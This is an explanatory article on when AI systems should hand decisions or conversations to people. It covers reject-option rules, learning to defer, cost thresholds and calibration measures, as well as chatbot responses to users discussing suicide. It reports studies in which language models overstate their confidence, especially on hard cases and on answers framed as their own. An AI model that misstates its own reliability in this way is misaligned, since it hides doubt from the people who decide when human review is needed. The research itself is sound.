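# Automatic handover to a human when an AI system is uncertain or a user is in distress

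## What it means for a system to hand over to a person

Automatic handover is the transfer of a decision or conversation from an AI system to a person, triggered by the system's own rules. Researchers also call it deferral or escalation. Most of the research concerns systems that sort or decide, such as models for loan approval, medical diagnosis and content moderation. Newer work concerns chatbots whose users talk about suicide or self-harm.

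Two invented cases show the range of handovers. In the first, a lender uses a model to approve or decline loan applications. One applicant has a spotless repayment record, but nearly all her income comes from a business she opened four months ago. The model's output is "approve", with an estimated 58% chance of being right. The lender requires 90%, so the application goes to a loan officer. In the second, a man spends an evening sorting out his household accounts with a chatbot. Near the end he types that his sister should have all the passwords, and that things will be easier for everybody soon. A second model, which scans the conversation for signs of danger, estimates a 96% probability that he is thinking about suicide. The chatbot's next reply gives him a crisis line number.

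### Two triggers

A trigger is the signal that starts a handover. In the loan case, the trigger is uncertainty, which concerns how likely the system is to be wrong. For the man with the passwords, it is emotional risk, which concerns the user's state. The system's uncertainty was very low in his case, and its advice about household accounts may have been correct throughout, so a rule based only on low confidence would not have handed his conversation over to a person.

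*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes of uncertainty, ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the information available to the model does not settle the answer. For example, some loan applicants with identical figures repay and others default, and more training data of the same kind would not help. A novel case is far from anything in the training data, such as the first application from someone in a trade where no earlier borrower worked. A filter can catch novelty before the model makes a prediction by comparing the input with the training data, but catching ambiguity generally requires examining the prediction itself.

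The reasons for involving a person also differ between the two triggers. The loan officer answers the same question as the model, so passing her the case helps only if she is likely to answer it better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at spotting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should decide despite its low confidence. With emotional risk, accuracy is only part of the reason for involving a person, who can also stay on the phone, come to the house or take away the pills. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) draws on 53 written accounts from people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis and on interviews with 16 mental health experts. The users had often gone to the chatbot because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening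 somebody, while the experts considered human contact essential in a crisis. The sample is small and consists of testimony, so it is better evidence of why people turn to chatbots in a crisis than of how many do.

Uncertainty and distress sometimes overlap as triggers. Someone about to spend a year at sea could also send the message about passwords, and if the score had been 40%, the system would have been uncertain whether the user was at emotional risk.

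Handover for uncertainty and handover for distress have separate histories. In 1970 C. K. Chow described an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, and researchers have called this the reject option ever since. The rule did not depend on who, if anyone, would deal with the rejected input. In a paper that first appeared in 2017, Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which trains a model to choose between answering and handing over, using data on how well the human does. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the human's expected error is the same on every input. For users in distress, search engines have shown crisis numbers for over a decade, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Chatbots drew sustained attention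 from 2025. From figures OpenAI released that autumn, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. In November the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated the leading chatbots an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support.

### Refusing, abstaining and asking

Handover is one of several things a system can do instead of simply going ahead. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists four responses for when a model is uncertain. The system can give no output, pass the case to another model, tell the user how uncertain the output is, or defer to a human expert, which is the only one of the four that is a handover.

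A refusal is a decision about a request, and the system makes it alone. ChatGPT is trained to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) lists this as a separate safeguard. The refusal comes with local crisis resources, so a single reply can contain both a refusal and the weakest kind of handover. In business software, the same distinction applies between blocking an action and deferring it. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) treats act, block and defer as three distinct outputs because each fails differently. A wrong decision to act can set off an unauthorized action, a wrong block stops a valid one, and a failure to defer hides doubt from the people who run the workflow.

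Abstaining is harder to define, because the literature uses the word broadly. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define it as refusing to answer, whether because the question has no answer, because the model's confidence is too low, or because answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Under this definition, a chatbot that replies "I don't know" has abstained even if nobody else takes up the question. A handover needs a person to receive it, which changes what a tester has to measure. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, counts human review as part of the system under evaluation, "not merely an abstention", which implies that a reviewer's mistake is also the system's mistake.

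An AI system that asks a clarifying question keeps the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, whose instructions do not specify which patient they concern. The agent should ask. If it lacks a tool that the job requires, it should stop, because no answer from the user will supply the tool. The distinction is less clear when the agent asks a member of staff. In a worked example from the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for mixed teams of people and agents, a customer with two open orders mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a colleague a question with fixed options, and a default takes effect if nobody replies in time. This is not a handover, because the colleague settles only one detail and the agent then finishes the job.

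### Four strengths of handover

Handovers differ in how much a person takes on. The weakest is a referral, in which the system tells the user where to find human help, such as a crisis line, but the user has to make contact. An alert goes further by telling a third person, perhaps a parent or a friend chosen in advance, that the user may be at risk. In a staff review, a company employee reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do next. In a takeover, the strongest form, a person replaces the system in the conversation or the decision. A case can go through several of these forms, not always in order of strength. ChatGPT, for instance, sends alerts only after a reviewer has looked at the case.

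The loan application ended in a takeover, as usually happens when a decision model defers. Consumer chatbots are near the other end of the range. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote in early 2026 that, to their knowledge, no company passed self-harm cases to the police or connected the user directly with a human helper. Clinicians call such a direct connection a "warm handoff", in which the first professional brings the patient to the next one in person or on the line. The primer cites research from a pediatric clinic in which warm handoffs were significantly better than electronic referrals at getting adolescents with depression and anxiety to engage with care, though this is only indirect evidence about chatbots. Participants in the Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop, who included staff of the leading AI companies, called the warm handoff a core design problem that remained largely unsolved.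 Volume must be part of the difficulty, given NPR's estimate of a million users a week.

### The chain from signal to human response

Every handover has four parts: a signal, such as a confidence score or a sign of suicidal intent; a threshold, the value of the signal at which the system hands over; the person who receives the handover; and what that person does next. If any one part fails, the handover can fail even when the other three work well.

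The signal that triggers a handover can be wrong. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues point out that standard training gives a model no option except to predict, so it appears highly confident even when it has no basis for its prediction. Signals of emotional risk can also fail. Common Sense Media's testers found that chatbots handled explicit crisis messages fairly well but missed warning signs that built up gradually, because the systems processed each message separately.

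A system with a sound signal still needs a sensible threshold for handing over. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which tested an added safety layer for chatbots, distinguishes under-escalation (a response too weak for the risk), no escalation at all, and over-escalation. A system can also assess the risk correctly and still not take the right action. For *DistressBench* (2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 25 leading models responded to them. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one required action, for instance by leaving out the specific crisis service that the scenario called for. Many of those replies may have offered some other help, so the figure does not measure abandonment. But it shows that detecting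 a crisis and acting on it are separate abilities, so a test of detection alone will overstate how well a system handles crises.

A system may have no one to hand over to, or the user may not want to be handed over. ChatGPT's alert feature does nothing for a user who hasn't named a contact, and when NPR had a new user set up an account, nothing in the process mentioned the feature. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people to rank six possible chatbot responses to a message about wanting to kill oneself. Immediate connection to a human was ranked first by 21.8% and last by 24.8%. The study also measured how far each person ranked crisis resources and human handoffs above responses that continued the conversation. The average advantage was 1.30 rank places among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with two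 or more markers of risk. On average, then, the people most likely to trigger a handover barely preferred these responses to continuing the conversation. Their stated preferences don't prove what would help them, but a referral works only if the user takes it up.

The person who receives a case may trust the machine's suggestion too readily or dismiss it out of hand. Punzi and colleagues describe a pilot study in which legal experts incorporated a faulty system's recommendations into their decisions even when those recommendations rested on irrelevant factors. The person may also receive no information about the case. When one worker passes tasks to another at the end of a shift, the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* includes a summary, the current status and the next action. A crisis-line number comes with none of this, so the caller has to start again. The consequences of a handover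 can also affect what users disclose in the first place. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospitalization. Users might therefore disclose less to a chatbot known to bring that about, which would leave it with fewer signs of distress to detect.

### The basic measures

Two measures, calibration and coverage, apply mainly to handovers triggered by uncertainty. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 loan decisions at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without a handover. If the lender's model decides 850 of 1,000 applications and hands the other 150 to a person, its coverage is 85%.

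A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for particular groups of cases. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) used how often OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy, which was about 80%, against a true figure of 78%. But the estimate was 38 percentage points too low for some groups of cases and 27 points too high for others, so a lender who checked only the average would have missed these errors.

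A detector of emotional risk might screen 1,000 conversations, in 10 of which the user is thinking about suicide. The base rate (the share of conversations that are true cases) is 1%. If the detector flags 9 of those 10, its sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) is 90%. If it leaves 891 of the 990 harmless conversations unflagged, its specificity (the share of harmless cases left unflagged) is also 90%. It has then flagged 108 conversations, 99 of them harmless, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) is about 8%. Lowering the threshold would tend to catch the tenth user but also flag more harmless conversations.

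All of these figures depend on how a true case is defined. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju scored a loan prediction as correct when it matched the recorded human decision to accept or reject the application, which is not the same as whether the borrower would have repaid. Suicide risk is even harder to label because it ranges from a passing wish to be dead, through planning, to an attempt, and a person can move in either direction within one conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A detector that identified those hundred people without error would have a positive predictive value of 100% for high risk, but only 3% or 4% for death by suicide.

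## Deciding when to hand over: costs, thresholds and learned rules

The lender in the opening example let its model decide alone only at 90% confidence or more. In choosing that threshold, the lender implicitly took a view about costs, even if nobody there wrote the costs down. Wrong decisions and loan officers' time both cost money, and the best threshold is the confidence at which the two expected costs are equal.

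### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Acting on a wrong answer costs c_w, and a handover costs c_l, which is mainly the labor of the person who takes the case. Acting on a right answer costs nothing, and for now the person never makes a mistake. If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it hands over, the cost is c_l. A handover is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

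p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 40 and a handover costs 10. The confidence threshold for acting is then 1 − 10/40, or 75%. At 80% confidence, acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the system should act. At 70%, the expected cost is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so it should hand over.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that, for a perfectly calibrated model, 1 − c_l/c_w is the only confidence threshold that minimizes expected cost, where c_l is the cost of deferring and c_w is the cost of an error. Chow's 1970 rule is the same rule with c_w set to 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* as follows: if deferring costs c, a model should predict only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

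The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so anyone can work out the ratio from the threshold. The lender's 90% threshold makes sense if a wrong decision costs ten times as much as a review. In a yes-or-no decision, the model's preferred answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so no case is worth handing over once a handover costs more than half as much as an error.

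The rule needs a small extension when the two errors differ in cost. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender 40, turning away a good borrower costs 20, and a review still costs 10. The model should approve when the chance of repayment is at least 75%, decline when it is at most 50%, and hand over in between. Madras and colleagues built one version of their system this way, with two cut-offs on a single score.

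### What overconfidence costs

The rule assumes that p is the true probability, but a real system has only an estimate, and good estimates are hard to get. If the model overstates its confidence by ten points on every case, a 75% threshold lets it act on cases where its true probability of being right is between 65% and 75%, which it should hand over. Acting on a case at a true 70% costs 12 on average, while a handover costs 10, so the loss is 2. The loss rises to 4 at 65% and falls to zero at 75%. If 200 of the lender's 1,000 applications are spread evenly across that range, the average loss is 2 and the total is 400, the cost of 40 extra reviews.

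If the model instead understates its confidence by ten points, the lender loses the same amount, provided the cases are spread as evenly above the threshold as below it. The model sends the loan officers applications between 75% and 85% that it should have decided itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that, in general, expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. Small biases cost little because the cases they misdirect lie close to the threshold, where acting and handing over cost nearly the same. Doubling the overstatement to 20 points doubles both the number of misdirected cases and the average loss on each, which quadruples the lender's loss to about 1,600.

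The lender can easily correct a constant bias by raising the threshold to 85%. But GPT-5-mini's estimates were far too low for some groups of cases and far too high for others, and no single threshold corrects both errors.

### A person who also makes mistakes

Loan officers get things wrong too. If the person errs at rate e, and those errors cost as much as the model's, then a handover costs c_l + e × c_w. The system should hand over when

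p < 1 − c_l/c_w − e.

With e = 0.1, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. The case at 70% confidence, which the system previously handed over, costs 12 if the system acts and 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14 if the loan officer does, so the system should keep it. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of deferring the same general form, a weighted term for the expert's error plus a fixed fee. If the fee is zero, the system hands over when p < 1 − e, which is whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model.

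The reviewer's error rate, e, has a large effect on the threshold. At these costs, a reviewer who errs a quarter of the time lowers the threshold to 50% and should receive no yes-or-no cases. A reviewer's error rate can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If e rose by that much across all cases, the threshold should fall by 11 points by late morning.

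The error rate also depends on the case. A loan officer who errs on 10% of applications overall may err on 30% of those where the model is uncertain, since an application that is unusual enough to be hard for the model can also be hard for a person. For those cases the threshold should be 45%. A lender that used the officer's average error rate would set it at 65% and pay for many reviews that made decisions worse.

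### The threshold for emotional risk

With a user in distress, the choice is no longer between two answers to the same question. Let q be the probability that the user is in danger, C_m the cost of missing a crisis and C_f the cost of a needless handover. No crisis line or reviewer can prevent all harm, so let h be the fraction of the harm that a handover averts. Without a handover, the expected cost is q × C_m. With one, the remaining harm is q × (1 − h) × C_m, and the chance that the user was safe all along adds (1 − q) × C_f. Handing over is cheaper when (1 − q) × C_f < q × h × C_m, which rearranges to

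q > C_f/(C_f + h × C_m).

If a needless handover costs 5, a missed crisis costs 1,000 and h is one half, the threshold is 5/505, or just under 1%. The system should therefore hand over even when the user is 99% likely to be safe. In a hundred conversations at that level of risk, the 99 needless handovers cost 495 in total, and the one that reaches someone in danger averts harm worth 500.

A weak human response raises the threshold. If the person who answers can do little and h falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 4.8%, and at 0.01 it is 33%. If h is zero, no level of danger justifies a handover, because the handover only interrupts the user. h could even be negative, for instance if the response frightens the user out of seeking any help. The formula therefore implies that a service with a poor crisis response should not try to compensate with a more sensitive detector. Improving the response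 helps the people whom the system already flags and also makes it worthwhile to flag people at lower risk.

Each strength of handover has its own C_f and h, and so its own threshold. Suppose a missed crisis still costs 1,000, a referral costs 1 when needless and averts a tenth of the harm, and a takeover costs 50 when needless and averts half. The referral is worth making once the probability of a crisis reaches about 1%. The takeover beats doing nothing from about 9%, but beats the referral only from about 11%, because the referral would already have averted some of the harm. On these figures, the system should show a crisis number from about 1% and bring in a person from about 11%.

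### Costs that nobody can measure

c_l is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because an employer can time its reviewers. The cost of a wrong decision is only partly visible. A lender finds out what a defaulted loan costs, but never whether a declined applicant would have repaid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap in fraud detection, where a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if it was approved.

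These quantities are much harder to estimate for emotional risk. Nobody can measure C_m, which includes deaths, in the same units as the annoyance of an unwanted crisis number. C_f is also hard to estimate because it includes not only that annoyance but also the effect on users who decide never to mention suicide to a chatbot again, and who leave no trace in the data. Since h compares what happened after a handover with what would have happened without one, a clean estimate would require a trial that withheld handovers from people who seemed to be in danger.

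The figures of 5, 1,000 and one half are therefore invented, and any company's figures would be largely invented too. The formula is still useful in reverse, to work out what a threshold implies about the harm of each error. A company that hands over at 1%, and believes that a handover averts half the harm, is treating a missed crisis as 198 times as bad as a needless handover. Its staff can debate whether that ratio is defensible more easily than they can debate a threshold alone.

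DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that costs are uncertain in ordinary business decisions too. Ruggieri and Pugnana say the cost of abstaining depends heavily on context, and they describe two ways to set a threshold without specifying it. The first sets a maximum error rate for the cases the system keeps, then maximizes coverage, the share of cases it keeps. The second fixes the coverage, then minimizes errors. To use the second, a lender with enough staff to review 150 of every 1,000 applications would run the model on past applications kept out of its training and set the threshold at the confidence level below which 15% of them fall. That threshold still implies a cost for errors. If it is 75%, the lender is acting as if an error cost as much as four reviews, even if its staff would estimate the cost differently.

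### Learning to defer

All the uncertainty thresholds described so far use a single error rate for the person. Learning to defer instead predicts how likely the person is to be wrong in each case.

In the original version, by Madras and colleagues, each training case adds to a total loss, a measure of error. A case adds the model's loss if the model predicts, or the human decision-maker's loss plus an optional fixed penalty if the model passes the case on. The system outputs a prediction and a probability of passing, and training adjusts both to reduce the error of the whole system, including the person.

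Madras and colleagues had no real decision-makers to test this on, so they trained a second model, with extra information, as a stand-in. One experiment used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. The researchers reversed a random 30% of the stand-in's decisions about defendants below the average age, which left it less accurate overall than the first model. The system learned to hand over more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones, and its best versions were more accurate than either the model or the stand-in alone. A person who is less accurate than the model on average can therefore still improve the system, provided that the system has learned which cases that person judges well.

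Mozannar and Sontag turned the method into something simpler to train. A model that sorts images into ten categories normally has ten outputs, one for each. They added an eleventh, "defer", and made all eleven compete for a total probability of 1. The loss on each training case is

−log(probability of the correct category) − m × log(probability of "defer"),

where m is 1 if the human expert got this case right and 0 if not. The first term pushes up the correct category. The second pushes up "defer", but only on cases where the expert was right. Once trained, the system picks whichever output is largest.

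Suppose the expert has a 90% chance of being right about a certain kind of image and the model's best guess has a 70% chance. Training drives the outputs toward 0.9/1.9 for "defer" and 0.7/1.9 for the best guess, or about 47% and 37%, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing their loss produces the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. An extension of the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues lacks this guarantee. When Mozannar and Sontag used it on the image task, the system learned never to defer, because the model's loss on the training images shrank to zero while the expert's stayed the same.

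### Why it can beat a confidence threshold

A plain confidence threshold uses no information about the human expert. A better method trains one model to do the task and a second to predict whether the expert will be right, then hands a case to the expert when the second model's confidence in the expert is higher than the first model's confidence in its own answer. Mozannar and Sontag used this method as their main comparison, and learning to defer still had two advantages over it.

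One advantage of training the model to work with an expert is that it can specialize. For example, a simple model might be able to draw only a straight line between two classes, while two groups of cases need different lines. If the model trains alone, it compromises and handles both groups badly. If the expert is perfect on the larger group, the model does better to ignore that group and fit the other. In 200 such simulated trials, the best setting of the paper's method beat the two-model comparison by an average of 6.39 percentage points.

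A single network also needs less data than two. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was perfect on five categories of image and guessed on the other five. With 2,000 training images, learning to defer reached 70.12% accuracy and the two-model method reached 62.33%.

The gain was smaller when Mozannar and Sontag simulated the expert from real people's answers. Their system reached 96.29% accuracy, against 95.09% for the comparison and 95.22% for the simulated human alone. It also handed over about 48% of the images, while the comparison handed over about 21%. The test didn't penalize handovers, so an employer that pays for each one might prefer the less accurate system. The two methods performed almost equally well at sorting tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither.

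The tweet experiment also showed that adding a fair reviewer can make a system less fair, depending on which cases reach that reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. The two-model method, which combined them, had a gap of 0.449, about twice that of the model alone. Learning to defer did not do significantly better.

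### The data on human performance

Each training example for learning to defer must include the case, the true answer and the person's answer, and organizations rarely have all three. In Leitão and colleagues' fraud example, analysts see only the hardest purchases, perhaps 5% of the total. Training would require them to judge thousands of easy purchases that they would never normally see. If there were several analysts, they would all have to judge the same purchases.

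Mozannar and Sontag suggest predicting the missing human labels. In the test based on real people's answers, they had human labels for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict the person's mistakes and used it to fill in the other 50,000. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the reviewed cases are not a random sample. The sample won't be random in any organization that already hands over its low-confidence cases. The same problem blocks updates, because a system in use has human answers only for the cases it handed over.

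They also see a drawback in specialization. A model that has learned to ignore the cases it passes on can't advise the analyst who receives them, and if no analyst is available, it has to decide cases it never learned to handle. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this kind of training and instead uses conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one.

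Learning to defer would be even harder to apply to distress, because people often disagree about the true answer, and the person who takes over does much more than give an answer that a researcher could mark right or wrong.

### Limits on human workload, and a medical test

Learning to defer tends to send cases to whoever is most accurate, so one person in a team can end up with most of them. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Their method lets an organization set a minimum and maximum share of cases for each person and for the model.

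Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the system estimates who was most likely to get each training case right and fills in the answers of anybody who didn't review that case. It then shifts these assignments as little as possible until every share is within its limits. In the second, it retrains on the adjusted assignments. The limit has the same mathematical effect as a higher c_l on every case that goes to an overloaded person. Because the limits apply during training, nobody has to adjust thresholds afterwards.

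AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* reports a test of the method on colon tissue images, which had to be sorted into normal, precancerous and cancerous. In the version with two pathologists, one was 91% accurate alone and the other 87%, while the model alone was 82% accurate. Together they reached 90.13%, with the model deciding 54% of the cases. That was much better than the model alone and slightly worse than the better pathologist, who would have had to read every image.

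Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error costs compared with a human reading. For every 100 images, the combined system makes about 8 fewer errors than the model alone but uses 46 human readings. Compared with the better pathologist alone, it makes about one more error and saves 54 readings. It therefore has the lowest total cost of the three if an error costs between roughly 6 and 60 times as much as a reading. A missed cancer could easily cost more than that, in which case the hospital should have the better pathologist read every image, if they have time.

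Sharing the work more evenly between pathologists reduced accuracy only slightly. Without limits, the better pathologist received 31% of the images and the other 15%. With balanced limits, the shares were 25% and 20%, and accuracy fell to 89.69%. When Nguyen and colleagues added a third pathologist, who was 99% accurate, the system without limits sent that person almost half of the images. Balancing the load then reduced accuracy from 97.42% to 96.35%. On a separate bone-imaging dataset, balancing raised accuracy, because the people who did best on the training images were not consistently the best on the test images. None of these experiments measured fatigue, so they probably understate the benefits of balancing.

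An organization whose staffing changes from week to week needs a handover rule that is easier to adjust. Ponomarev (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, ranks cases by how much a handover should improve the result. If two reviewers call in sick, the manager can raise the cut-off so that the system hands over fewer cases, without retraining anything.

### When the reviewers or the data change

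A learned rule is fitted to the people and cases in its training data, and both can change. Mou and colleagues studied changes in the person. Their system decides whether to hand over each case using a record of whether the expert was right on recent handovers, along with the time pattern seen in training. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. Its average AUROC, the chance that a scan with a given finding scores higher than a scan without it, was 0.836, compared with 0.792 for ordinary learning to defer. They had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain. In a smaller test on everyday images, they replayed the actual answers of three people, and accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. One weakness is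 that the system gets the expert's results only on cases it hands over, so if it stops handing over to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered.

Changes in the cases do more damage. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five that hand over a case when the model's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in a set of 101,442 images, about 3% of which showed it. If a method hands over the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it hands over more. On ordinary test images, both learned methods worked well at first and then got worse, one after handing over about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. The second had learned to hand over mostly images that showed glaucoma,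 whether or not the model would have classified them correctly.

The researchers then added visual noise to the test images. At a moderate level of noise, the method with the shortcut got worse at every rate of handover, meaning it was handing over images it would have classified correctly and keeping ones it got wrong. Two of the five uncertainty methods still worked as intended. The best of them, SWAG, measures how much the answer varies across slightly different versions of the same network. But with simple thresholds, one uncertainty method did badly even on ordinary images, and with others a tiny change in the threshold could make the system hand over everything.

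This is good evidence that a learned rule can be fragile, but it only partly tests learning to defer. Neither learned method used data on how well a human reads the images, and both treated a handover as a fixed penalty. The study therefore tested whether the methods could spot the model's own errors, but not whether they could adapt to the person, which is the main advantage Madras and colleagues claimed.

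Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on images from a camera that had supplied none of the training data. No model classified these images well enough for a meaningful comparison of handover methods. A clinic that bought such a camera would need a way to notice the problem, and would then have to send every image to a doctor until someone retrained the model.

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system shouldn't rely on a single handover rule in changing conditions. Their system estimates how much of its uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data and uses that estimate to choose between rules. Both versions of this approach outperformed the best existing methods in fraud detection, where criminals change their tactics in response to the detector.

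## Measuring how uncertain a model is

To apply any uncertainty threshold, the system must estimate, before anyone knows the answer, how likely the model is to be right. Researchers judge these estimates on calibration and on ranking, which is how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more doubtful score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

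A model's confidence estimates can be poorly calibrated and still rank problems fairly well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 that were clear and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Its estimates nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.714, and it solved 23.5% of the problems it had rated at 75% or more, against 7.1% of the rest. A threshold calculated from the consequences of each kind of error would have failed here, but a mathematician with time for only 17 of the problems could have used the ranking to choose which ones.

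### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which researchers usually adjust for length. They also compute the entropy at each step, −Σ p log p over all the candidate tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Neither measure requires running the model again, but many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities.

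Token probabilities reflect a model's uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris" although they are the same answer. Training a model to be an assistant also distorts these probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam rose by 3.7 points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points.

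In long answers, the signal that a model is uncertain fades quickly. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that token entropy jumps when a model starts to make something up, then halves within one token. Once the false claim is part of the text, the words after it are easy to predict, even though more false claims tend to follow.

### Asking the model

Another approach is to prompt the model to assess its own answer. In a method called P(True), the system shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". The system can also ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which works with any chatbot and takes a few extra words.

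In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years. For a margin of one year they gave 34.2%, while official life tables put the true figure at 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. This is a problem for handover because confidence is most inflated on the hard cases that a human most needs to see. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on the life-expectancy test, averaging 53.5% confidence and scoring 54.2%.

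ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was also one of the newest from Google.

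Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers as either the model's or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's, by 16 points under P(True) and by 18 points when they asked for a percentage. A developer can reduce this bias without retraining by giving the model its answer as if the user had written it.

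### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording.

Suppose a bank customer asks a chatbot how long she has to dispute a card payment. The system samples ten answers, no two worded alike. A second model compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Six turn out to mean 60 days, three mean 90 and one means 120. In the counting version of the measure, for which *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, the semantic entropy is

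−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. Counting exact wordings would also give 2.30 here, missing the fact that six of the answers agree. If the bank's threshold is 0.4, the question goes to a member of staff. At that threshold, one stray answer in ten (0.33) would not trigger a handover, but two that agree with each other (0.50) would.

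Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing their meanings to group them. It can group them wrongly, and in one case it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

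### Ensembles

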